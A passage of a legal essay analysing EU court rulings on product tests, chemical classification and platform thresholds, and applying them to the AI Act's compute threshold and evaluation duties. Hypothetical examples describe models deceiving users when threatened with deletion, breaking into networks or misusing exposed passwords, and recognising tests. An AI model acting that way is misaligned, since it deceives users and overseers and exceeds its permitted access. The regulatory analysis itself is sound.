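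Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General (independent adviser) assigned to the appeal, sided with Dyson. *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2023), published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarizes her opinion. She thought the General Court had examined whether the Commission could reject one particular test with a dust-loaded container, when the issue was whether it could adopt the test with an empty one. In her view, the Commission must have known that the empty-container test misled consumers, and the lack of an alternative did not justify using it.

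The Court of Justice disagreed and ended the case on 11 January 2024. It held that a breach isn't serious just because the law left the Commission no discretion (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2024). The difficulty of interpreting the directive and the technical complexity of the problem could excuse the mistake.

Ćapeta was right that an unrealistic test does not become informative because a realistic one is open to doubt. But the rule on damages also exists so that public authorities are not too afraid of large claims to act, and that reason would apply strongly to a regulator working with new AI tests. The labels had been in use for more than four years when they lapsed. A developer that kept a model off the EU market because of an unlawful test could likewise win its case but receive no damages.

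### The wording of an AI statute

Suppose an EU law tells the Commission to identify AI models that pose a serious risk "in actual use" and lets it choose the test. The Commission picks 500 fixed questions about hacking, which the model answers once each, without tools. Laboratories that repeat the test get nearly the same score. But real users give models tools and let them work for hours, so the benchmark, like testing a vacuum cleaner with an empty receptacle, doesn't reflect actual use. Under the reasoning of the 2017 judgment, the Commission would have exceeded its power even though the test was repeatable.

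If the law instead required the Commission to classify models "by their scores on standardised benchmarks", the legislature would have made that choice itself, and the Commission would have the power to use the same 500 questions. A developer could still argue that choosing them was a manifest error or disproportionate, but those arguments are harder to win.

The Dyson judgments therefore weaken the claim that capability criteria survive legal challenge more easily. A capability score suits a law about what a determined attacker could do with a model. If the law concerns how the model behaves for ordinary users, that score could be as unrepresentative as a vacuum cleaner test with an empty bag. A propensity test in realistic conditions would fit that law better, even if its results varied more.

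A realistic AI test could have the same problem as Cenelec's loaded test. Suppose an evaluator lets each model try to break into a network until it reports that it has finished, uses up its computing budget or runs out of time. Different models will stop at different points. The results would give some information about each model, but they would be a poor basis for a single pass mark. In 2004 the Commission also asked Cenelec for methods that would prevent manufacturers from programming vacuum cleaners to recognise a test and react to it, a concern that applies to AI models too.

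An American court might be more forgiving if the statute did not mention real use. In the waste water case, the D.C. Circuit required only a "rational relationship" between a test and real conditions, a much weaker standard than "as close as possible". But if Congress had written "during use", judges would interpret those words for themselves under *Loper Bright*, and they could easily reach the same result as the EU courts.

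Directive 2010/30 did not say what the Commission could do if no valid and realistic test existed yet. A legislature can avoid the Commission's difficulty by including such a provision. It could, for example, allow a less realistic test for a fixed period if the regulator publishes the test's limitations with the results.

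## Titanium dioxide: a hazard classification resting on one study

The EU courts had to assess the Commission's science in a dispute over titanium dioxide, the white pigment in many paints, plastics, toys, medicines and cosmetics. They had not needed to do so when they annulled the vacuum cleaner labels, because the Commission's test broke the directive anyway. The Commission had classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens, largely because of one study in rats. The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025 but criticised how the General Court had reached it. The case is useful for thinking about AI propensities because the harm appeared only under particular conditions.

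### Suspected of causing cancer

The EU's 2008 regulation on classifying and labelling chemicals, known as CLP, deals with *hazards*, the harm a substance can cause. Other rules cover *risk*, how likely that harm is in a given factory or home. CLP puts carcinogens into category 1A (known to cause cancer in people), 1B (presumed) or 2 (suspected). The evidence must come from reliable and acceptable studies, and the substance must have an "intrinsic property to cause cancer".

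In 2016 France's health and safety agency proposed category 1B for titanium dioxide when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment, which advises the European Chemicals Agency, chose category 2 by consensus in September 2017, and the Commission adopted that classification in October 2019. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. The entry covered powder containing at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across, according to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). According to a note to the entry, the danger arises when people inhale so much dust that their lungs can no longer clear it properly.

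The 1% threshold was precise and a laboratory could check it, but that didn't protect the classification because the companies challenged the evidence that the powder caused cancer.

Companies had to apply the warning from October 2021. Under the Court of Justice's statute, a regulation that the General Court annuls stays in force until any appeal fails, so the classification lasted until 1 August 2025. An AI developer that won a case against an EU regulation might also have to obey it for years afterwards, but the delay does not apply when the court annuls a decision against one company.

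### Dust in a rat's lung

Uwe Heinrich and colleagues published the rat study in 1995. Female rats breathed very fine titanium dioxide for up to two years, and 32 of 100 developed lung tumours, compared with 1 of 217 rats that breathed clean air.

Dust can cause tumours in rats without being poisonous in the usual sense. Cells called macrophages swallow particles and carry them out of the lung. If they take in too much, they slow down, dust builds up, and the lung becomes inflamed, which can lead to tumours. A study with excessive "lung overload" therefore provides little evidence about the particular substance.

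The committee checked for this with a calculation from the toxicologist Paul Morrow. He had proposed that clearance starts to slow when dust fills about 6% of a macrophage's volume and stops at about 60%. The volume of the dust is

V = m / ρ,

where m is its mass and ρ its density. The same mass of dust takes up more room if its density is lower.

Suppose a macrophage with a volume of 1,000 cubic micrometres holds 1,200 picograms of titanium dioxide. The solid material weighs about 4 picograms per cubic micrometre, so the dust would fill 300 cubic micrometres, or 30% of the cell. But very small particles stick together in clumps with gaps between them. If half of each clump is empty space, the density falls to 2 and the dust fills 60% of the cell, the point at which clearance stops. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the study.)

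The committee used the density of separate particles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the 2022 judgment, the General Court held that the committee had failed to take account of the characteristics of the tested particles, their tendency to clump, and the lower density of the clumps. This made its finding of acceptable overload "implausible". By relying on the committee's opinion, the Commission made the same manifest error of assessment.

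Mayer Brown (2022), a law firm that represented the winning industry side, went further. It claimed that the committee had relied on two studies, and that both involved excessive overload by the committee's own criteria once the calculation used the right density. The Court of Justice later held that judges should not have answered this scientific question.

### Whether one study was decisive

The Commission and France objected on appeal that the General Court had treated the Heinrich study as decisive, although CLP requires regulators to weigh all the evidence together. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who had sided with Dyson against the Commission in the vacuum cleaner appeal, agreed with them. She thought that calling one study decisive contradicted the idea of weighing evidence.

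The Court of Justice disagreed. According to Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025), the Court held that a committee may give some evidence more weight than the rest, and that the General Court had not disregarded the other evidence by calling one study decisive. The committee's wording showed that the Morrow calculation had been decisive in its acceptance of the study.

An AI regulator could face the same analysis. Suppose it cites twelve evaluations in a decision against a model, but eleven show nothing unusual and its conclusion depends on the twelfth. A developer needs to find a serious error only in the twelfth, and the regulator can't defend the decision by citing the other eleven.

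### How far judges may go

The Commission and France had a better argument about the density, which was that the General Court had done the committee's scientific work for it. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, reports that the Court of Justice agreed. Deciding whether the committee's density value was appropriate, given the clumping, required a scientific assessment, so the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review.

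The Court still upheld the annulment because the committee's opinion did not show that it had considered clumping when it chose the density. An EU authority with wide discretion must be able to show a court that it used that discretion and considered all the relevant factors. Scientific uncertainty about the right value did not excuse the omission. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, quote the Court as saying that the General Court "did not err in law" on this point.

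So a judge may ask whether the experts considered clumping, but may not say what density they should have used. Courts had applied the same approach to coal-tar pitch, which the Commission had classified as toxic to aquatic life by assuming that all of a group of chemicals in the pitch would dissolve in water. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that neither the Commission nor the Chemicals Agency could show it had considered how little of these chemicals the pitch releases.

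Ćapeta would have sent the titanium dioxide case back to the General Court. She wrote that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists", and believed that the committee had known about clumping. In her view, a poor explanation for choosing a density did not prove that the committee had ignored a relevant fact. She would have let judges overturn the choice of density only if it was scientifically impossible. Fieldfisher, which advises industry, objects that almost nobody could prove this impossibility, and that judges would be left checking formalities.

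The legal scholars Weimer and Morvillo shared her concern about judges. After the 2022 judgment, they argued in *Out of balance* that the General Court had overstepped its limited role in reviewing technical decisions, and they saw this as part of a wider trend in the case law since *Pfizer*.

The Court of Justice's distinction is workable but less clear than it sounds. A judge has to know some science to say that clumping was relevant. The committee could also probably have satisfied this part of the ruling by keeping the same density and explaining why in a few paragraphs. The ruling encourages regulators to write down their reasons, which has some value even when the conclusion stays the same, because other scientists can then find any mistakes.

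For AI, the equivalent of the density might be a test setting. Suppose the Commission finds that a model tends to deceive its users, based on runs in which the evaluator told the model that its operators were about to delete it. The Commission's experts know that this threat may have changed the model's behaviour, but their report doesn't discuss this. A court could annul the decision for that omission without deciding how often the model deceives people in normal use. A developer would have a much weaker case for annulment if the experts had run the test with and without the threat and explained why they still relied on the result.

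### Properties "in and of itself"

The General Court also gave a separate reason for annulling the classification: titanium dioxide did not have the intrinsic property to cause cancer. CLP does not define "intrinsic". The judges read it literally, as referring to "properties which a substance has in and of itself". They relied on several facts:

- The hazard came only from breathable particles in a certain form, physical state, size and quantity.
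- It appeared only when the lungs were overloaded.
- It was a form of "particle toxicity", which other dusts that barely dissolve can also cause.
- The committee had itself called the hazard "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

The Commission pointed to other substances, such as nickel and lead powders, whose classifications take account of particle form or size. The judges answered that some property specific to the substance had still been decisive in those cases.

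That answer makes more sense than the point about quantity. Every poison needs a large enough dose, so needing a high dose doesn't by itself show that a harm is not intrinsic. A more useful test is to change the substance and keep the conditions the same. If an equal volume of a different low-toxicity dust causes the same tumours, titanium dioxide's chemistry explains little. Nickel's chemistry does matter if nickel powder causes cancer and a harmless dust of the same particle size does not.

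Ćapeta read intrinsic properties more broadly, to include "hazards emanating from a specific form, physical state, characteristic or use" of a substance. She relied on international classification rules, earlier EU cases and CLP's aim of protecting health. Lung damage harms a worker whether it is caused by the particles' chemistry or by their shape and number.

The Court of Justice did not choose between these readings. It treated the General Court's discussion of "intrinsic" as an additional reason that the annulment did not depend on. The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2025) notes that the dispute over the term therefore remains unresolved. A company can cite the General Court's reading in a later case, but it can't claim that the EU's highest court has approved it.

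The meaning of "intrinsic" is a question of law, as the meaning of "during use" was in the Dyson case, so a future court need not defer to the Commission on it, even though the General Court called the mistake a manifest error.

### A model's tendency or its instructions

Suppose an EU law let the Commission restrict AI models with an "intrinsic tendency" to break into computers. One model never does this under ordinary instructions, but does it in 12% of runs when told to finish the job at any cost. Its developer would say the instruction caused the break-ins, just as lung overload caused the tumours.

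Evaluators could test that claim by giving ten other models the same job and the same instruction. If those models also break in about 12% of the time, the instruction explains most of the behaviour. If they break in only 1% of the time, something about the first model explains the other 11 percentage points, and the nickel comparison fits better. The same check works for tools, since a model that misuses a password only when its tools expose one may have an unusual tendency or may be doing what nearly every model would do.

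The General Court's literal reading would be hard to apply to any AI model, because a model does nothing until someone gives it an input. It would also open capability criteria to challenge. A model may be able to break into a network only with the evaluator's tools and prompts, so a developer could argue that this skill, too, belongs partly to the test conditions. The regulator has a good answer if weaker models fail with the same tools. It can defend a propensity finding in the same way, but only if the evaluators ran comparison models.

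### Where the parallel breaks down

The intrinsic-property argument depends on CLP's use of that phrase. A legislature writing AI rules could avoid the argument by regulating tendencies that appear "under reasonably foreseeable instructions and tools". The requirement to consider all the relevant factors would still apply, because it does not depend on CLP's wording.

Regulators can ignore everyday exposure when they classify a substance's hazard under CLP because other rules deal with exposure later. An AI law may have no such second stage. If the regulator decides on release in a single step, it would be an error to ignore the conditions in which people will use the model.

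A propensity is defined partly by the conditions that trigger it. Glass is fragile because it breaks when something hits it, and that fragility is a property of the glass. Developers also shape conditional tendencies through training. They can often train a model to refuse an instruction to finish at any cost, whereas a paint maker can't train its pigment not to clog lungs.

The rats breathed heavy dust for most of their lives, whereas a user can type a reckless instruction to an AI model in seconds, and the developer often writes the model's standing instructions and chooses its tools. Because these conditions are part of the product, a regulator could fairly hold the developer responsible for them, though less so for an elaborate scenario that only an evaluator would construct.

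The comparison with ten other models shows how one model differs from the rest, but not whether it is safe. If every model breaks in 12% of the time when told to finish at any cost, that may be a good reason to regulate them all, even though the behaviour is not unusual. A dust that harms the lungs in the same way as other dusts raises a similar concern, which is why Ćapeta's reading suits a law meant to protect people.

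Repeating a two-year rat study takes at least two years, while an evaluator with access to a model can often rerun a test under different instructions in days. The Chemicals Agency's committee had to interpret a study from 1995, but an AI regulator that never varied the test conditions would struggle to explain why.

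## User counts under the EU Digital Services Act

The Commission lost the titanium dioxide case because nobody could show that its experts had considered how the particles clump. It can defend its decisions more easily when the legislature has set the decisive number in law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million users, and in late 2025 the General Court twice upheld that number. In the same few months, the court annulled two decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

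### A threshold of 45 million

Under the DSA, online platforms must publish how many people in the EU use them in an average month. Once a platform's six-month average reaches 45 million, about 10% of the EU's population, the Commission must designate it a "very large online platform". According to the General Court's judgment on Amazon's challenge (2025), the provider must then assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to elections. It must also pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, publish an archive of its advertisements, share data with researchers and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025).

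The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU triggers extra duties, much as the training-compute figure does in the EU AI Act. Both numbers are easy to check, but they stand in for a danger that they do not measure. A careless marketplace with 44 million users therefore escapes the extra duties that a careful one with 46 million must meet.

Under the DSA, companies count their own users. The Commission may set a method in a delegated act, but it had not done so by March 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the figures could therefore differ between companies. For example, one platform might count a person who visits on a phone and a laptop as one user, while another might count two.

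### Zalando's two user counts

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second business makes it an "online platform" under the DSA. It published two user counts, and the Commission used the larger one, more than 83 million, to designate it in April 2023. Zalando argued that the right figure was around 30 million, which it had estimated from the outside sellers' share of the value of its sales.

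The General Court ruled against Zalando on 3 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explains in a press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), that the relevant users were those who had been exposed to the outside sellers' information, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando could not identify those users. When it and an outside seller both offered a product, their offers appeared on the same page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million users as exposed.

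Sales were a poor guide to how many visitors saw outside sellers' information. If that information appeared on 36% of product pages, in line with Zalando's estimate, and every visitor opened two product pages at random, about 59% of visitors, or 49 million people, would see it at least once. That is above the threshold.

Zalando also challenged the threshold itself, first arguing that the law is too uncertain because it does not specify how to count users. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) reports the court's answer that legal certainty does not require rules to remove all doubt. The DSA lets each provider choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. The missing delegated act did not change the court's answer, and neither did the more detailed counting rules in a related EU law, the Digital Markets Act.

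Zalando complained of unequal treatment because different companies counted users differently. The court suggested that any providers using doubtful methods were failing to comply with the DSA, and that the law itself was not at fault. Even so, two platforms' figures may still not be comparable, and the user count would probably fail the 1972 Chrysler definition of an objective test. Zalando was poorly placed to press the point because its total was almost twice the threshold. A platform with 46 million users by one reasonable method and 44 million by another would have a better case.

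Finally, Zalando argued that the threshold was disproportionate because a platform's number of users does not show whether it is dangerous. The court replied that people can use a large marketplace to sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the EU's population, so the criterion was not manifestly inappropriate. The court also found that including users who had seen only Zalando's own goods was not disproportionate, because Zalando was free to exclude them if it had a reliable way to do so.

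Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, including claims that the General Court reversed the burden of proof and undermined legal certainty. The burden of proof may matter most for AI because, if the ruling stands, a company that can't separate out the part of a measurement the law covers may have to accept the whole figure.

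### Amazon's challenge to the number

Amazon had published a count above 45 million and did not dispute that it met the threshold, so it had to argue that the threshold itself was unlawful. The Commission objected that Amazon was really challenging the duties, which the designation decision had not imposed. The General Court agreed to consider the argument because the decision applied the threshold and would be invalid if the threshold were.

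In a judgment of 19 November 2025, the court agreed that the duties interfere with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. But it applied the same lenient standard as in the hormones case and rejected Amazon's arguments.

Amazon argued that marketplaces cannot cause "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they do not depend on one another and form no system. The court answered that the DSA covers risks to society as a whole. Amazon also said that advertisements and reviews on its site are mostly about products and so pose little danger to elections or public health. But its own advertising terms banned political campaigning, religious advocacy and pictures of children cycling without helmets, and the court took such rules as a sign that users might post harmful content.

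A better argument from Amazon was that large marketplaces protect their reputations and sell fewer illegal goods than small ones. Without deciding whether this was true, the court held that even if large marketplaces had checked their sellers effectively so far, they could still expose a great many people to illegal content in future. In the terms used for AI models, Amazon argued that its propensity for harm was low, and the court let the legislature regulate its capacity for harm. A developer whose model scores above a legal limit on a dangerous-capability test would get a similar answer if it argued that the model had never misbehaved.

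Amazon and bevh, a German trade association, proposed replacing the fixed number with either qualitative criteria or a presumption that a company could rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the DSA, but rejected them because judging each platform separately could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon replied that the extra work would be small, since few platforms are so large, but it did not dispute that the process would take longer. The court rejected qualitative criteria on that ground, because delay would postpone the duties and use up money the Commission needed for supervision. The court never properly explained why a rebuttable presumption would be too slow, but it didn't have to, since under its standard of review a law is not unlawful just because a milder option exists.

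This reasoning is good support for the claim that objective criteria survive challenge more easily than judgments about character. The legislature could defend the number because the alternative was less certain, but the number did not have to be accurate or uniformly measured.

Amazon also alleged unequal treatment in several ways:

- *Platforms popular in one country.* A site used by everyone in Denmark, which has about six million people, would never reach 45 million, however much it influenced Danish elections. The court answered that the threshold is about risks at EU level, and that the EU has a democratic process of its own.
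- *Online retailers.* A shop that sells only its own goods can have as many customers as a marketplace and escape the duties. The court accepted the distinction because a shop knows what it lists, whereas a platform carries other people's information and is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about.
- *Social networks and search engines.* Amazon said that they pose dangers that marketplaces do not, so the law should not treat them alike. The court replied that marketplaces can cause many of the same kinds of harm.

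The cost argument failed partly because Amazon and bevh described complex changes to computer systems but gave no estimate of the cost. Amazon also criticised the economic assumptions in the Commission's impact assessment. The court held that flaws in the assessment would not be enough by themselves, because the legislature does not always need such a study and is not bound by it. This narrows the reach of *Spain v Council*, the cotton case, which the Council lost because it could not show that it had considered labour costs. A developer challenging an AI threshold would have to do more than find mistakes in the supporting study.

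A court can therefore uphold a crude numerical threshold that fits the risk poorly, at least if the legislature chose it and had a sensible reason for not using something more precise. AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reports that Amazon said it was disappointed and intended to appeal.

### A counting method in the wrong legal form

The Commission did worse in court when it counted users itself. It charges very large platforms a yearly fee for their supervision, and it based each provider's share for 2023 on user numbers. To count users, it wrote a common method that relied on data from outside companies, and it attached the method to the decisions setting each provider's fee. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both sued.

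The legal problem was the kind of act the Commission had used. An *implementing* act applies a law to particular cases or ensures that everyone applies it in the same way. A *delegated* act, like the vacuum cleaner regulation, adds to the law, and the European Parliament or the Council can block it. The fee decisions were implementing acts. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* reports that on 10 September 2025 the General Court held that the counting method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The legal journal eucrim adds that by avoiding that procedure, the Commission had upset the balance of power between the EU institutions.

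"Essential" means something different here than in the Dyson case. In Dyson, it described a political choice that only the legislature could make, so even a delegated act could not change it. In the Meta and TikTok cases, the Commission could choose the method, but only through the procedure that lets the Parliament and the Council object.

The court annulled the two fee decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months, so the Commission did not have to return the money during that time. It found no error in the duty to pay a fee for 2023, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The 45 million threshold and the companies' designations were not at issue. Brussels Signal reports that the 12 months run from the date the judgments become final, while Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* gives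 10 September 2025 as the start. The losing side normally has two months and ten days to appeal, so without an appeal the period would end in about November 2026 by Brussels Signal's account and in September 2026 by the Gazette's.

The Commission called the ruling a "purely formal correction", according to the payments news site PYMNTS, and said it would adopt a delegated act and then new fee decisions. It could also add the method to its existing delegated regulation on fees, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The court's objection to the legal form does not prevent the Commission from choosing the same method again. A new legal form would not resolve Meta's substantive complaint. Meta told The Star that loss-making companies pay nothing, even if they have many users, and leave others to pay more.

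The ruling is consistent with Zalando's defeat a week earlier. The Commission could designate Zalando without a delegated act because it relied on a figure that Zalando had published, but it had to follow the rulemaking procedure to impose its own method on companies.

AI regulators could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a law imposed a fee that rises with a model's score on a cyber evaluation, and required the Commission to set out the scoring method in a delegated act. If the Commission described the prompts, tools and scoring rules only in an annex to its decision about one developer, that developer could have the decision annulled even if the method was excellent. An American court reached a similar result in *NicQuid*, an e-cigarette case, when it found that FDA had imposed a general evidence requirement through individual refusals. Following the proper procedure takes time, which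 is a particular burden for AI tests because they may need frequent revision. A legislature could reduce the delay by letting the Commission update technical details through a quicker procedure, as long as the law clearly states which details those are.

### How much evidence rebuts a number

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, does let a company argue that the regulator has drawn the wrong conclusion from a number. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that have a significant impact on the EU market, control an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched position. Verfassungsblog (2024), a site on constitutional law, explains that the Commission presumes all three if a company meets certain thresholds. These cover the company's size, including its market value or turnover, and its service's user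 numbers over three years. The user threshold is 45 million a month, as in the Digital Services Act.

A company that meets the thresholds can try to rebut the presumption. *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, by the law firm Noerr, describes this as a safeguard against "false positives", or incorrect designations. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, but designated TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a gatekeeper.

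ByteDance argued that raising doubts, or offering evidence that looked convincing at first sight, should be enough for the Commission to open a fuller market investigation. According to LexBlog, the General Court disagreed in July 2024 and required sufficiently substantiated arguments that clearly challenge the presumption. The Commission had found ByteDance's arguments too weak "manifestly to call into question" what the numbers implied, and the court upheld that finding (General Court, 2024).

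One of those arguments was that TikTok was a challenger to established companies and so could not be entrenched. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU* explains that TikTok's status as a challenger in 2018 did not rebut the presumption about its present position. TikTok had since grown quickly and strengthened its position, even after Meta launched Reels and Google's parent company, Alphabet, launched Shorts.

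The standard makes designation quick but risks leaving some companies wrongly designated. An AI developer facing a similar presumption would gain little by arguing that the number is a crude measure of danger, since the legislature knew that when it chose a presumption. It would do better to test its model with a method the regulator could repeat and show that the results contradict the specific danger the law presumes. If the law presumes that a model can give serious help to an attacker, evidence that the model rarely offers such help unasked would not rebut the presumption.

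## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and evaluation duties

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, works much like the Digital Markets Act. It sets a threshold for the computation used to train an AI model, and exceeding it creates a presumption that the developer may try to disprove. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must test the model for serious dangers and reduce them. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers that breach them since 2 August 2026.

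### Models with "systemic risk"

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that every provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

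Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the Act as amended in July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that qualified in 2024 might therefore not qualify two years later, even if it had not changed.

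The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but it names no benchmark for comparing capabilities. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a million billion operations a second, would pass that figure in just under twelve days. The total includes later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, so two developers could add it up differently. But developers reserve computing power long before they train a large model, and Recital 112 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives this planning as a reason for requiring early notification.

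Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

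The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the seven criteria the Commission must consider: the model's parameters, training data, training computation, types of input and output, capability evaluations, reach among businesses, and number of registered users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. No criterion covers what a model tends to do, so propensities matter only after classification, if at all.

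A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. As Article 52 is worded, a provider whose rebuttal failed doesn't have this right, even though its model may fall further behind the most advanced ones over time.

### Critics of the threshold

Governments and researchers criticise the 10²⁵ threshold for opposite reasons. One criticism is that it covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass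 the threshold within months.

Others worry that the compute threshold may miss capable models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) explains that more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) and reinforcement learning all weaken the link between computation and ability.

The complaints that the threshold is too high and that it is too low can both be true. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold. If the largest training runs had grown to 10²⁷ operations by then, a model just above the threshold would have used about a hundredth of the computation of its strongest rivals. Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on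 whether the aim is to regulate a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models of the day. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the second aim.

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. It relies on an MLex report of an internal note.

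### The duty to test and the Code of Practice

Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

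Article 55 imposes a duty to test, in the terms used earlier, and sets no pass mark. A poor result can still lead to further duties, because the provider must deal with the risks it finds.

The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to a Commission consultation paper republished by Open Future (2025), independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including industry. The Commission promised signatories who follow it "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", in the words of EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

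A provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). Following the standard would create a presumption of compliance, which following the Code does not. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission also asks providers that haven't signed the Code to report how they intend to comply.

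The Code lists model propensities, alongside capabilities, among the sources of risk that a signatory should assess. It cannot bind a provider that did not sign, and Article 55 does not mention propensities.

The Commission could still use the Code as evidence. Article 55 requires every provider of these models to assess systemic risks "including their sources". If most leading developers treat a model's tendency to act without permission as a source of risk, a company that ignored it would have to explain why. It could argue that propensity tests are too unreliable to be useful, and published criticisms of those tests would support that argument.

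The Code may restrict the Commission more than it restricts companies that have not signed it. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it cannot depart from them in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A signatory that followed the Code could argue by analogy that the Commission may not fine it for failing to do more.

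### Inspections, orders and fines

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission test models itself if it has too little information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these tests. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and for as much access as the provider's own staff have. The Commission must check whether an expert has worked for any provider in the previous twelve months, and the provider may object to the choice of expert.

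The regulation covers access in detail but does not specify the test's number of attempts, prompts, tools or scoring, and does not require evaluators to keep transcripts. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This secrecy protects the test, but it can leave the Commission with the only record of how it got a result, and that record may be incomplete. In the second Chrysler case, the government's laboratory did not write down where it had put the metal block.

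The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models
- measures to reduce a risk, if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. If a provider's testing is poor, the Commission therefore apparently can't use that power to order a better test. It would have to fine the provider, or run its own evaluation and act on the results.

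Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider any commitments made under a code of practice when setting the amount.

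Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. Under the implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply and may use up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider may see every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Normally, only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not pass it on. Neither the provider nor these advisers may see the Commission's internal documents.

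### Contesting a classification

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The model scores 40 on a respected set of capability tests, while the best models score 85. The developer notifies the Commission and argues that the model poses no systemic risk.

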